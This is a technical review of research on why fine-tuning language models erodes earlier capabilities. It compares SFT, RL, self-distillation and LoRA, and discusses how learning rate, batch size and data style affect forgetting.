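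Results from a different dataset in the same paper favour the style explanation. This dataset contained invented operations on digits, with fixed answers that worked through each calculation in a set sequence of steps. Only 5% to 10% of the tokens were highly improbable, far fewer than in the answers about invented facts, but the two smaller models lost even more, ending with averages of 3.2 and 16.6. The comparison is rough because the length of training also differed.

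*MixSD* also examined how the weights moved, which bears on the role of curvature. The total size of the change correlated only weakly with forgetting (0.02 to 0.34). A measure of how far the change favoured sensitive directions correlated more strongly (0.56 to 0.82), but it has exceptions too. When the 8-billion-parameter model learned the digit operations, training on a mixture with $\lambda=0.3$ moved the weights in more sensitive directions than training on fixed answers did (1.39 against 1.25, where 1 is the average for a random direction). Yet the model lost 5.6 points with the mixture, compared with 18.7 with fixed answers.

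### Why perplexity may be the wrong measure

Perplexity combines two things that affect training differently. Let $P$ be the teacher's distribution over the next token and $Q$ the student's. The student's average loss on the teacher's text is

$$-\sum_a P(a)\log Q(a) = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

Training on new samples can reduce the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models disagree, but not the entropy $H(P)$, which measures how unpredictable the teacher's choice is.

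Suppose each three-digit number is one token, and the teacher and student both choose evenly among the 900 possibilities. The average loss is $\ln 900 \approx 6.8$, which is very high, but the divergence between the models is zero, and the updates from different examples cancel out on average. Now suppose the teacher always opens its reasoning with "We", and the student gives that word a probability of 1 in 900. The loss is again 6.8, but all of it now comes from divergence, and every example pushes the student toward "We".

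This could explain why number lists with high perplexity did little harm, although the LessWrong post does not report the divergence. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes the most destructive updates to "confident conflicts", in which the student gives the training token a low probability and strongly prefers another. If that is right, this kind of improbable token could do harm even if average perplexity correlates only weakly with harm. In De la Fuente and Conmy's work on Qwen3-32B, masking the least expected tokens recovered part of the GPQA loss, but those tokens may also be the ones that carry the teacher's style.

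### Reasoning models and student-consistent data

In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to keep a teacher's ideas while removing its style. The student was Qwen3-8B, and the teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that is better at programming. Their method, TESSY, has the two models write each training response together. The student writes connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher writes the substance. Each model drafts up to 20 tokens at a time, and a small classifier cuts the draft where that model's part should end. The student also writes the final answer after the reasoning.

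Huang and colleagues trained on 80,000 programming answers for up to nine epochs, or about 5,600 steps, which is far more training than in a small run. LiveCodeBench-Pro and OJBench test programming, the skill being trained, while GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025 test other abilities.

| Training answers | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 18.8 | 60.2 | 69.2 |
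| Written by the teacher | 22.1 | 8.7 | 55.8 | 66.5 |
| Written by the student from the teacher's solution | 19.3 | 14.2 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
| Best of five by the student | 26.1 | 18.3 | 60.6 | 66.8 |
| Written jointly (TESSY) | 36.7 | 25.4 | 59.3 | 70.1 |

Training on the teacher's answers more than halved the OJBench score, even though they were meant to improve programming. Training on the joint answers raised it, although the teacher wrote up to 78% of their tokens. The share of teacher-written text therefore predicts the damage poorly. Which parts the teacher writes seems to matter more.

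A teacher model's style is hard to change by instruction. Huang and colleagues showed the teacher an example of the student's final answers and asked it to write the same way. The teacher's answers looked similar to the student's, but training on them still caused severe capability loss. The researchers suspect that the long reasoning before each answer kept the teacher's style.

Training on text the student wrote itself can also hurt reasoning. When the student wrote its reasoning after seeing the teacher's solution, training on that reasoning lowered its AIME 2025 score by 6.9 points, a larger drop than from training on the teacher's own answers. A model that already has the solution may skip the searching and checking it would otherwise need, so the text would be in the student's own words but would not follow its usual way of reasoning.

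A related model was also a worse substitute here than in the rewriting experiment. Qwen3-8B scored 1.9 points lower on OJBench when trained on joint answers prepared for Qwen3-30B-A3B than when trained on those prepared for Qwen3-8B itself. When the mismatch was reversed, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 2.8 points lower.

The student's earlier training also matters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, improved from 5.8 to 11.4 on OJBench after training on GPT-OSS-120B's answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-8B got worse because its earlier training had been more thorough. This fits the style explanation, since changing style does less harm to a model that was trained less thoroughly in its original style. But the Llama model also started from a much lower score, which left more room to improve.

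Even with the joint answers, Qwen3-8B's programming scores fell early in training, returned to their starting level by the third epoch and then rose above it. A run of a few hundred steps could end during that dip, so this method's gains may not carry over to small datasets.

### What would decide the matter

The experiments so far mostly compare text that is both familiar and probable with text that is neither. A decisive test would vary familiarity and probability separately.

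| | Text the student finds probable | Text the student finds improbable |
|---|---|---|
| The student's way of reasoning | Its ordinary replies: these repair damaged students | Its pirate replies: little loss outside IFEval |
| Another model's way of reasoning | Not yet tested separately | Llama 3.1 8B's chat replies: large losses in mathematics for several students |

The missing case could be tested by sampling many teacher answers to each prompt and training on those to which the student assigns the highest probability, as long as they still follow the teacher's steps and checks. If these answers did as much damage as the teacher's ordinary ones, that would strongly support the style explanation. If they did almost none, improbable text would be the better explanation. The pirate result is already evidence that improbable text alone isn't enough to cause the damage, but the strength of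 that evidence depends on how improbable the pirate replies were, and on whether the student confidently predicted different words or was merely uncertain.

The compared answers would also need to be the same length, because short answers can suppress reasoning regardless of their source. Researchers should compare student models that have learned the new task equally well, to avoid mistaking faster learning for greater harm. They would also need more than one reasoning test, since the source of the answers affected GPQA scores but not MATH scores in De la Fuente and Conmy's animal-welfare runs.

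## Does SFT forget because its data are off-policy, or because it is badly tuned?

Poor training settings explain most of the heavy forgetting in the experiments central to this dispute. On-policy training still does less damage when the settings are wrong, and on some tasks even when they are right. Almost all the evidence comes from instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

### Reinforcement learning forgets less

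The case against off-policy data began with comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning (RL). Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on solving mathematics problems, answering chemistry questions and choosing the right call to a software tool. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics answers and GPT-4o the chemistry answers. For RL, they used GRPO, which takes a group of the model's own answers to the same prompt (64 here) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

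The team trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between accuracy on the new task and the average score on six general benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, the benchmark average hardly moved with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains on the new task came with large losses on the benchmarks. The methods were compared at equal new-task accuracy, so SFT did not forget more just because it had learned the new task better.

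*Retaining by Doing* found the same pattern in four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The three training tasks were checkable instructions, MMLU questions, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Each task had 10,000 to 13,000 training examples, and Llama 3.3 70B wrote the SFT answers. After training a model on one task, the team tested it on the other two, on mathematics and on two safety benchmarks. The table gives the results in points for the larger models; a negative loss means the score improved.

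| Model and new task | Gain with SFT | Loss elsewhere with SFT | Gain with RL | Loss elsewhere with RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

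Some of the loss is probably a change in output format. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's chat replies with GPT-4's, the Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons before training, 42.0% after RL on Countdown and 0% after SFT on the same task. The zero score suggests that the model had stopped writing ordinary replies.

RL differs from SFT in several ways, and both teams tested which one mattered. RL often includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, but *Retaining by Doing* found that removing it changed little, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. RL also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version that learned only from the model's correct answers, and it forgot about as little as GRPO. An offline method that used both correct and incorrect answers from other sources forgot about as much as SFT. The two methods that forgot less both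 trained on answers written by the current model.

*Retaining by Doing* found that SFT caused little or no forgetting when the training answers were refreshed only once per epoch. Qwen models wrote new answers at the start of each epoch and were trained on the correct ones, and they matched ordinary SFT on the new task. Self-SFT, which trains on correct answers that the original model wrote once before training, still caused heavy forgetting.

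### Why on-policy training might stay close to the original model

A new task often has many correct answers, and some are much closer to what the model already does. Suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.30, correct answer B with probability 0.01, and wrong answers the rest of the time. The table shows three ways to make it always right, with the KL divergence of each resulting model from the original.

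| | Original model | Keeps only its own correct answers | Always gives A | Always gives B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.30 | 0.968 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of B | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of a wrong answer | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the original, in nats | 0 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 4.61 |

(A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural.) Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the model's own correct answers is always the smallest possible move. Let $p$ be the original model, $C$ the set of correct answers, and $q$ any new model that gives only correct answers. Then

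$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid C)) - \ln p(C)$$

The second term depends only on how often the original model was right, and here it is $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$. The first term is zero only if the new model chooses among the correct answers in the same proportions as the original. For a model that always gives B, the first term is 3.43 and the total is 4.61.

RL with a right-or-wrong reward repeatedly makes this kind of small move, so it tends to end near the original model, a tendency the team calls "RL's razor". SFT moves the model towards whatever answers the dataset contains, which may resemble A or B. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) makes a similar argument with a simple one-token model. Even when every training answer is correct, SFT can cause forgetting by also teaching arbitrary preferences among correct answers.

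To test whether how far a model moves from the original determines how much it forgets, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on two image tasks, recognising clothing and telling even digits from odd ones. For an even digit, any even label counted as correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone. Across SFT and RL together, the network's divergence from the original on the digits explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

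In the same experiment, SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's original behaviour caused less forgetting than RL did, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. The experiment supports on-policy training, but because both SFT datasets were fixed in advance, it also shows that off-policy data can work just as well if they keep the model close to its original behaviour.

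Self-SFT is a problem for the theory. It trains on the original model's own correct answers, which are the closest target according to the proof. Yet when Llama 3.2 1B learned MMLU questions this way in *Retaining by Doing*, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 points it lost with answers from the 70-billion-parameter model. Its divergence from the original model was 39.3 after Self-SFT, against 4.1 after GRPO. The choice of data alone cannot explain why the model moved so far from the original when the target was close. Training may have taken large steps or repeated a limited sample of answers.

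Divergence also predicts forgetting less well in other experiments. In *Retaining by Doing*, the correlation between the two was 0.52. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the relationship on two instruction-tuned models and two datasets. Larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on the other, although each correlation was based on only six runs.

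### Self-distillation fine-tuning

RL needs a way to score answers, while many datasets contain only examples of good ones. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* offers an on-policy method for such data, called self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). One model serves as both student and teacher. The student receives only the prompt. The teacher also receives the example answer, with a request to respond in its own way. Each training step works as follows:

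1. The student writes an answer to the prompt.
2. At each position in that answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training shifts the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move a small part of the way, typically 1% to 5%, towards the student's.

If $x$ is the prompt, $y^*$ the example answer, $\hat{y}$ the student's answer, $\pi_\theta$ the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher, the loss is

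$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y^*, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big) \right]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over answers the student might write. (The paper's equations put the student first in the divergence, but its experiments put the teacher first.) The example answer only changes the probabilities that the teacher gives to the tokens in the student's answer, whereas in ordinary SFT it is the target.

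The method relies on the teacher being correct and close to the original model. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the prompts by itself and all of them when shown the example. Seeing the example moved the model 0.68 nats from its usual behaviour, while SFT moved it 1.26 nats.

The paper compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same six general benchmarks as the earlier study of RL. The model averaged 65.5 on them before training.

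| New task | Accuracy before | After SFT | After SDFT | General average after SFT | General average after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT learned more and forgot less than SFT on every task. The biggest difference was in instruction following after chemistry training, where the IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 35.3 with SFT and to 66.8 with SDFT. SDFT was also better at teaching facts about natural disasters that happened after the model's pretraining, scoring 98% on questions that depended on those facts indirectly, compared with 80% for SFT.

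SDFT's advantage over SFT depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry, SDFT scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with 7 billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion. The student can also pick up odd habits from the teacher, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when it has been given no text. SDFT took about four times as long as SFT because the student generates answers during training.

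The comparison has a weakness. For each method, the team tried several learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs, then kept the version with the best score on the new task. This rule ignores forgetting, so the team would have kept a version that scored one point higher on the new task even if it lost ten points everywhere else.

### The same data with gentler settings

Joshi and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same tool-use data with different settings, training for two epochs each time, and averaged the results over three seeds.

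| Training | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | General average | IFEval | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 41.2 | 65.0 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| SFT, aggressive | 0.00005 | 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 40.1 | 47.4 | 70.5 |
| SFT, gentle | 0.00001 | 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 61.2 | 71.6 |
| SDFT | 0.00001 | 64 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 69.1 | 65.4 | 71.6 |

With the gentle settings, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, equivalent to one question on the small tool-use test, but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier ability. The smaller batch size increased the number of training steps from 126 to about 506, which let the model learn the task in smaller updates. Lin and colleagues had already reported that small learning rates can limit the loss of earlier ability while only slightly reducing performance on the new task.

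The team then repeated four of the comparisons from *Retaining by Doing*. They kept the SFT answers from the larger Llama model and changed only the learning rate and batch size. Each cell gives the change in points on the new task, followed by the average change on other tasks.

| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
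| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

In the first row, a loss of 33 points disappeared and the model also learned more. The training answers were off-policy in both runs, so off-policy data alone cannot have caused the loss. In the 1-billion-parameter model, GRPO still forgot slightly less in both tasks.

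The original comparison may also have favoured RL by accident. In these reruns, GRPO used a learning rate of 0.000005, while SFT with the original settings used 0.00005 for the larger model and 0.0001 for the smaller one. Joshi and colleagues took the SFT rates from the training script released with *Retaining by Doing*, but the paper's appendix lists 0.000005 for the larger models. At that rate, with a batch size of 32, the 8-billion-parameter model lost 1.6 points after instruction training, so the published loss of 27.8 points probably came from the higher rate.

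*Retaining by Doing* had considered this objection and tested Self-SFT with a learning rate ten times lower. This reduced forgetting, but the model no longer reached the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs. The reruns used different training answers and reduced the batch size from 128 to 16 or 32, which gave the model many more updates per epoch. Either change could explain why the gentler settings worked better in the reruns.

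### SFT and SDFT, both tuned for retention

To compare SFT and SDFT more fairly, Joshi and colleagues chose the settings for each by adding the gain on the new task to the change in average score across nine kinds of earlier ability. They tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for SFT, and 42 settings for SDFT because they also varied how fast its teacher changed. They tested on chemistry, tool use and a third task, questions from the US bar exam.

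| New task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Gain with SFT | Loss elsewhere with SFT | Gain with SDFT | Loss elsewhere with SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT was competitive with SDFT on chemistry and tool use but clearly worse on the bar exam, where it learned less and forgot almost twice as much. Most of the extra forgetting was in mathematics and programming. The mathematics score fell by 19 points with SFT and by 2 with SDFT, while IFEval fell by 23 points with both. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern.

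The bar exam result is more striking when only a small loss is acceptable. If earlier abilities may fall by at most 2 points on average, the best SFT setting tried gains 7.3 points on the exam and SDFT gains 8.6. With a limit of 3 points, SFT still gains only 7.3, but SDFT gains 18.5.

SDFT also needs careful tuning. When the researchers chose its settings by new-task score alone, its capability loss rose from 3.2 to 6.4 points on chemistry and from 5.4 to 8.5 points on the bar exam, even though the bar exam score improved by only 0.1 points. SDFT was still less sensitive to the learning rate than SFT. On all three tasks, it had a wider range of learning rates between noticeable forgetting (2 points) and severe forgetting (12 points). It also lost less than SFT at rates beyond that range.

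At the highest learning rate, 0.0001, scores on tests with written answers fell by about 20 to 49 points across the three tasks and both methods, while scores on tests with fixed answer options fell by 3 to 8. A developer who checked only MMLU could miss most of the damage, and the training loss and weight drift would not reveal it either. The paper does not report the KL divergence of these runs, so it is unclear whether the gentle runs forgot less because they stayed closer to the original model, as the theory of RL's razor predicts.

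### A cheap way to choose the settings

Testing nine kinds of ability after each of 21 training runs is a lot of work, so Joshi and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The first is to run fewer tests. Most abilities rose and fell together, so using just three tests led to the same settings as using all nine. The three were MMLU, mathematics problems, and WildGuardTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests. The researchers chose these tests using the chemistry results and then confirmed the choice on the other two tasks. Two of the three require written answers, where the damage is easiest to see.

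The second shortcut is to run fewer training jobs:

1. Start with the smallest batch size, such as 16, and the middle learning rate on the list.
2. If earlier abilities fall by more than 2 points on average, try a lower rate next. Otherwise try a higher one. With seven rates, three runs complete the search.
3. Take the run with the best sum of gain and retention, and repeat it with the next larger batch size. If the result is no better, stop.

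This procedure took four runs per task instead of 21. It found the best SFT settings for chemistry and tool use, but its settings for the bar exam scored 2.7 points below the best. The researchers tested it on results they already had for one 7-billion-parameter model, so it could do worse elsewhere. They also updated all the model's weights in every run, and LoRA may need different learning rates.

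### What remains of the on-policy case

Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT settings by their best trade-offs between new-task score and retention, in a sweep that included learning rates as low as 0.00001 and batch sizes as small as 16. When they repeated the chemistry experiment on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, high accuracy still required a substantial loss. But Joshi and colleagues, using the same chemistry questions and the same 7-billion-parameter model, gained 34.6 points with a loss of 1.4. They also had trouble reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting reported in the SDFT paper, even when they ignored retention. An unidentified difference in training or testing may be adding to the reported losses.

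A more direct test of on-policy data keeps the teacher and the loss the same and changes only whether the student or the teacher writes the answers. Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, using 1,200 training runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral 3 3B, both instruction-tuned. In half of the runs the student wrote the answers, as in SDFT. In the other half the teacher wrote them after seeing the example. Retention was almost the same in both halves, but the teacher's answers helped the student learn tasks that contradicted its usual behavior, such as arithmetic in base nine.

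This is good evidence that sampling from the student is not what protects earlier abilities, but it has two limits. First, Zuin and colleagues mainly report results at learning rates low enough that no run lost more than 5 points, and four of their five general benchmarks use fixed answer options. Both choices would hide the kind of loss that aggressive training causes. Second, the teacher was a copy of the student, so the experiment did not test training on a different model's answers, which can damage reasoning as the previous section described. Ordinary SFT learned the most on most tasks, but most versions of self-distillation retained more than SFT did at the level of learning they reached.

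How well the data suit the student may matter more than whether they are on-policy. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen base model and an instruction-tuned Gemma model were both fine-tuned on answers written by a larger Qwen model. The Gemma model forgot much more broadly. The Qwen model scored higher on GPQA Diamond after SFT than the RL-trained models did.

On-policy training can also cause heavy forgetting. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. They compared GRPO and SDPO, which both train on the student's own answers. SDPO is a relative of SDFT whose teacher sees feedback on the student's answer. After the last stage, the SDPO model scored 9.9% on tool use, down from 48.9% before any training, and a version whose teacher changed faster collapsed completely. The GRPO model finished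 above its starting level in every category. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports the opposite ranking after training on a single programming task, where SDPO balanced learning and retention better than GRPO. The results of on-policy methods therefore depend on the task and the settings too.

For a small dataset, then, the first remedy to try is SFT with a low learning rate and a small batch, with the model checked on written-answer tests. If the model cannot learn the task that way without a large loss of capability, as with the bar exam, SDFT may be worth the extra computation. The SDFT paper estimates that it takes 2.5 times as much computation as SFT, while Joshi and colleagues estimate 1.9 times as much for training and 1.3 times once testing is included.

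Better tuning may not be enough to prevent forgetting in reasoning models. When *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers that contained no reasoning, SFT lowered its accuracy on the medical task from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT raised it to 43.7%. Choosing settings by new-task score cannot explain this drop, though it can hide forgetting on other tasks. A format shift is the more likely cause, since the model's responses shrank from about 4,600 tokens to 3,300 with SFT, but only to 4,200 with SDFT.

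## Do LoRA and similar methods prevent the loss?

LoRA does not reliably prevent capability loss. It often causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning when researchers choose each method's settings only to improve learning. When models trained with the two methods have learned the same amount, either method can cause less forgetting. The large losses that Riemer and colleagues measured after training on 1,000 examples all came from LoRA runs.

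### A small correction to a large matrix

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix $W$ and adds a correction, the scaled product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

$B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank. The developer chooses $r$ and the scaling factor $\alpha$. $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

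If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, $B$ and $A$ contain 131,072 numbers each, or 262,144 together, which is 1.6% of the number in $W$.

LoRA can have a large effect even though it trains few numbers. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row. Each entry of $BA$ is one number from $B$ times one from $A$, so 8,192 trained numbers can change all 16.8 million weights in the matrix. Riemer and colleagues conclude that LoRA is as prone to overwriting knowledge as full fine-tuning.

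The rank limits the form of the correction, because an input $x$ affects it only through the $r$ numbers in $Ax$. But plain LoRA doesn't keep the correction out of the steeply curved directions, where a small change does the most harm. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found a substantial loss with plain LoRA and recovered about 4 points by penalising the changes that most affect old abilities.

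The size of LoRA's correction to the weights depends on $\alpha$ and the learning rate. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that dividing the correction by the rank $r$ makes the first update about equally large at every rank. Doubling either $\alpha$ or the learning rate doubles that update.

LoRA training with small weight updates can avoid the loss. *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a classification task for one epoch with many combinations of settings. The top five runs beat the original model on every test, both of the new task and of existing abilities. Four of them used a learning rate of 0.00005, and four used an $\alpha$ of 8, both at the low end of the settings tried. However, these runs were chosen after the results were known, and accuracy on the new task improved less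 than the calibration of the model's confidence did.

### Learning less and forgetting less

LoRA's reputation for protecting old abilities comes in large part from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024). They trained Llama 2 7B, a base model, on programming and mathematics, tuning the learning rate separately for full fine-tuning and LoRA. Some runs used question-and-answer datasets of about 110,000 programming examples (73 million tokens) or 395,000 mathematics examples (103 million tokens), for up to 16 epochs. Others used up to 20 billion tokens of plain code or mathematical text.

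The study measured forgetting by the average score on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, a school science test. After training on the programming examples, the average was 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64. But LoRA at rank 64 also learned less, scoring 41.7% on HumanEval after four epochs, while full fine-tuning reached 49.7% after eight. After 16 epochs of training on mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 had forgotten nearly as much as full fine-tuning, with averages of 56.7% and 55.9%.

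These results may not carry over to small runs on an instruction-tuned model. The two question-and-answer datasets had about 110,000 and 395,000 examples, whereas a small run might have 1,000. All three forgetting tests are also multiple choice, so they could miss damage to the answers a model writes itself.

A method that reduces forgetting can also leave a model worse overall. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small model that classifies text, on several tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But LoRA had less to forget because it had learned less, and its final average accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning.

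### On small datasets, LoRA learns nearly as much

Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate for each. On small and medium datasets, LoRA generally reached the same loss on the new task as full fine-tuning. It did worse when the dataset held more information than the correction could store. In some runs it also did worse with large batches, regardless of rank, even on a dataset of only 10,000 examples. To match full fine-tuning, it needed a learning rate about ten times higher and corrections in all layers, not only the attention layers. The experiments did not measure forgetting.

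O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found much the same with 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks. LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in loss on new examples of the task. Its best learning rate was 0.001, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. In runs of this size, a well-tuned LoRA model learns almost as much as a fully fine-tuned one, so learning less can explain little of any protection LoRA gives against capability loss.

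Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a guide for developers, warns that people often keep their full fine-tuning learning rate when they switch to LoRA. That rate is too low for LoRA, so the model learns less and probably forgets less too. The developer may then credit LoRA for a reduction in forgetting that a lower learning rate would also have produced in full fine-tuning.

### Comparing models that have learned the same amount

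A developer who needs a certain gain on a new task should compare the losses from LoRA and full fine-tuning at that gain. In a hypothetical example, full fine-tuning gains 20 points on the new task and loses 10 elsewhere, while LoRA gains 12 and loses 5. LoRA loses less here, but a gentler full fine-tuning run might also gain 12 points and lose only 4.

Biderman and colleagues made this comparison in their own training runs, and the results differed by domain. In programming, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval and forgot less, but in mathematics full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

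An earlier study found that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning, but it used only the learning rate that was best for learning. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained Llama 2 7B for one epoch on the same mathematics data and included the other rates as well. Full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting throughout, provided it used the same type of optimiser as pretraining. In GPT-2 small, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a fully fine-tuned one that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. When Liu and colleagues kept only the best rate for learning, they reproduced the earlier result.

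This explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Their test on the 7-billion-parameter model covered only mathematics, where Biderman and colleagues had already found full fine-tuning preferable. LoRA might still be preferable for programming at that size.

O'Neill and colleagues tested something closer to small-scale fine-tuning, training 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Llama models on 5,000 examples for one, two, four or eight epochs. Before training, the models scored 78% on IFEval. Qwen3-8B, fully fine-tuned on a customer-support task, scored 73% after two epochs and 34% after eight. Across the tasks, models trained with LoRA did at least as well on the new task as fully fine-tuned models and lost similar amounts on IFEval.

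They had chosen the learning rates by loss on the new task, which doesn't measure forgetting. Judging by $\alpha$ times the learning rate, their LoRA runs began with steps about 80 times as large as those in most of the top runs in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*. The experiment is good evidence that LoRA does not protect a model from aggressive training, but it does not show which method causes less capability loss when researchers tune both for retention.

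The learning rate can matter more than the choice of method. Among the full fine-tuning runs by Joshi and colleagues that came within 3 points of the best new-task score, forgetting varied sharply and could exceed 12 points on chemistry and tool use. In the programming runs of Biderman and colleagues, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning was 9.5 points, though that study used different tests. Lin and colleagues tested LoRA and several other remedies and found that none completely removed the trade-off.

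### Intruder dimensions

LoRA and full fine-tuning also change the weights in different ways. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

A part responds to inputs along $v_i$ and produces an output along $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) compared these parts before and after training in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They call a direction in the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every corresponding direction in the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. LoRA put many intruder dimensions among the ten strongest parts of each matrix, while full fine-tuning almost never did.

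To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the team weakened the strongest one in each matrix without retraining. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, reducing these intruders to 30% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Weakening original parts of similar strength made forgetting worse. The damage therefore came from particular directions that the new skill hardly needed. Similarly, in the experiment by Palit and colleagues, removing the strongest direction of the weight change restored old facts.

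Shuttleworth and colleagues found that, despite its intruders, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning at equal accuracy on six text-classification tasks. At high learning rates, however, it produced more intruders and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Their models also had more intruders and forgot more with $\alpha$ fixed at 8 than with $\alpha$ set to twice the rank, so a small $\alpha$ does not by itself prevent forgetting.

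When the team trained models on six tasks in a row, LoRA instead caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. They merged each finished correction into the weights before starting a new one for the next task, and intruder dimensions accumulated. This is the opposite of the BERT result, and the reason is unclear, since both studies used small text-classification models.

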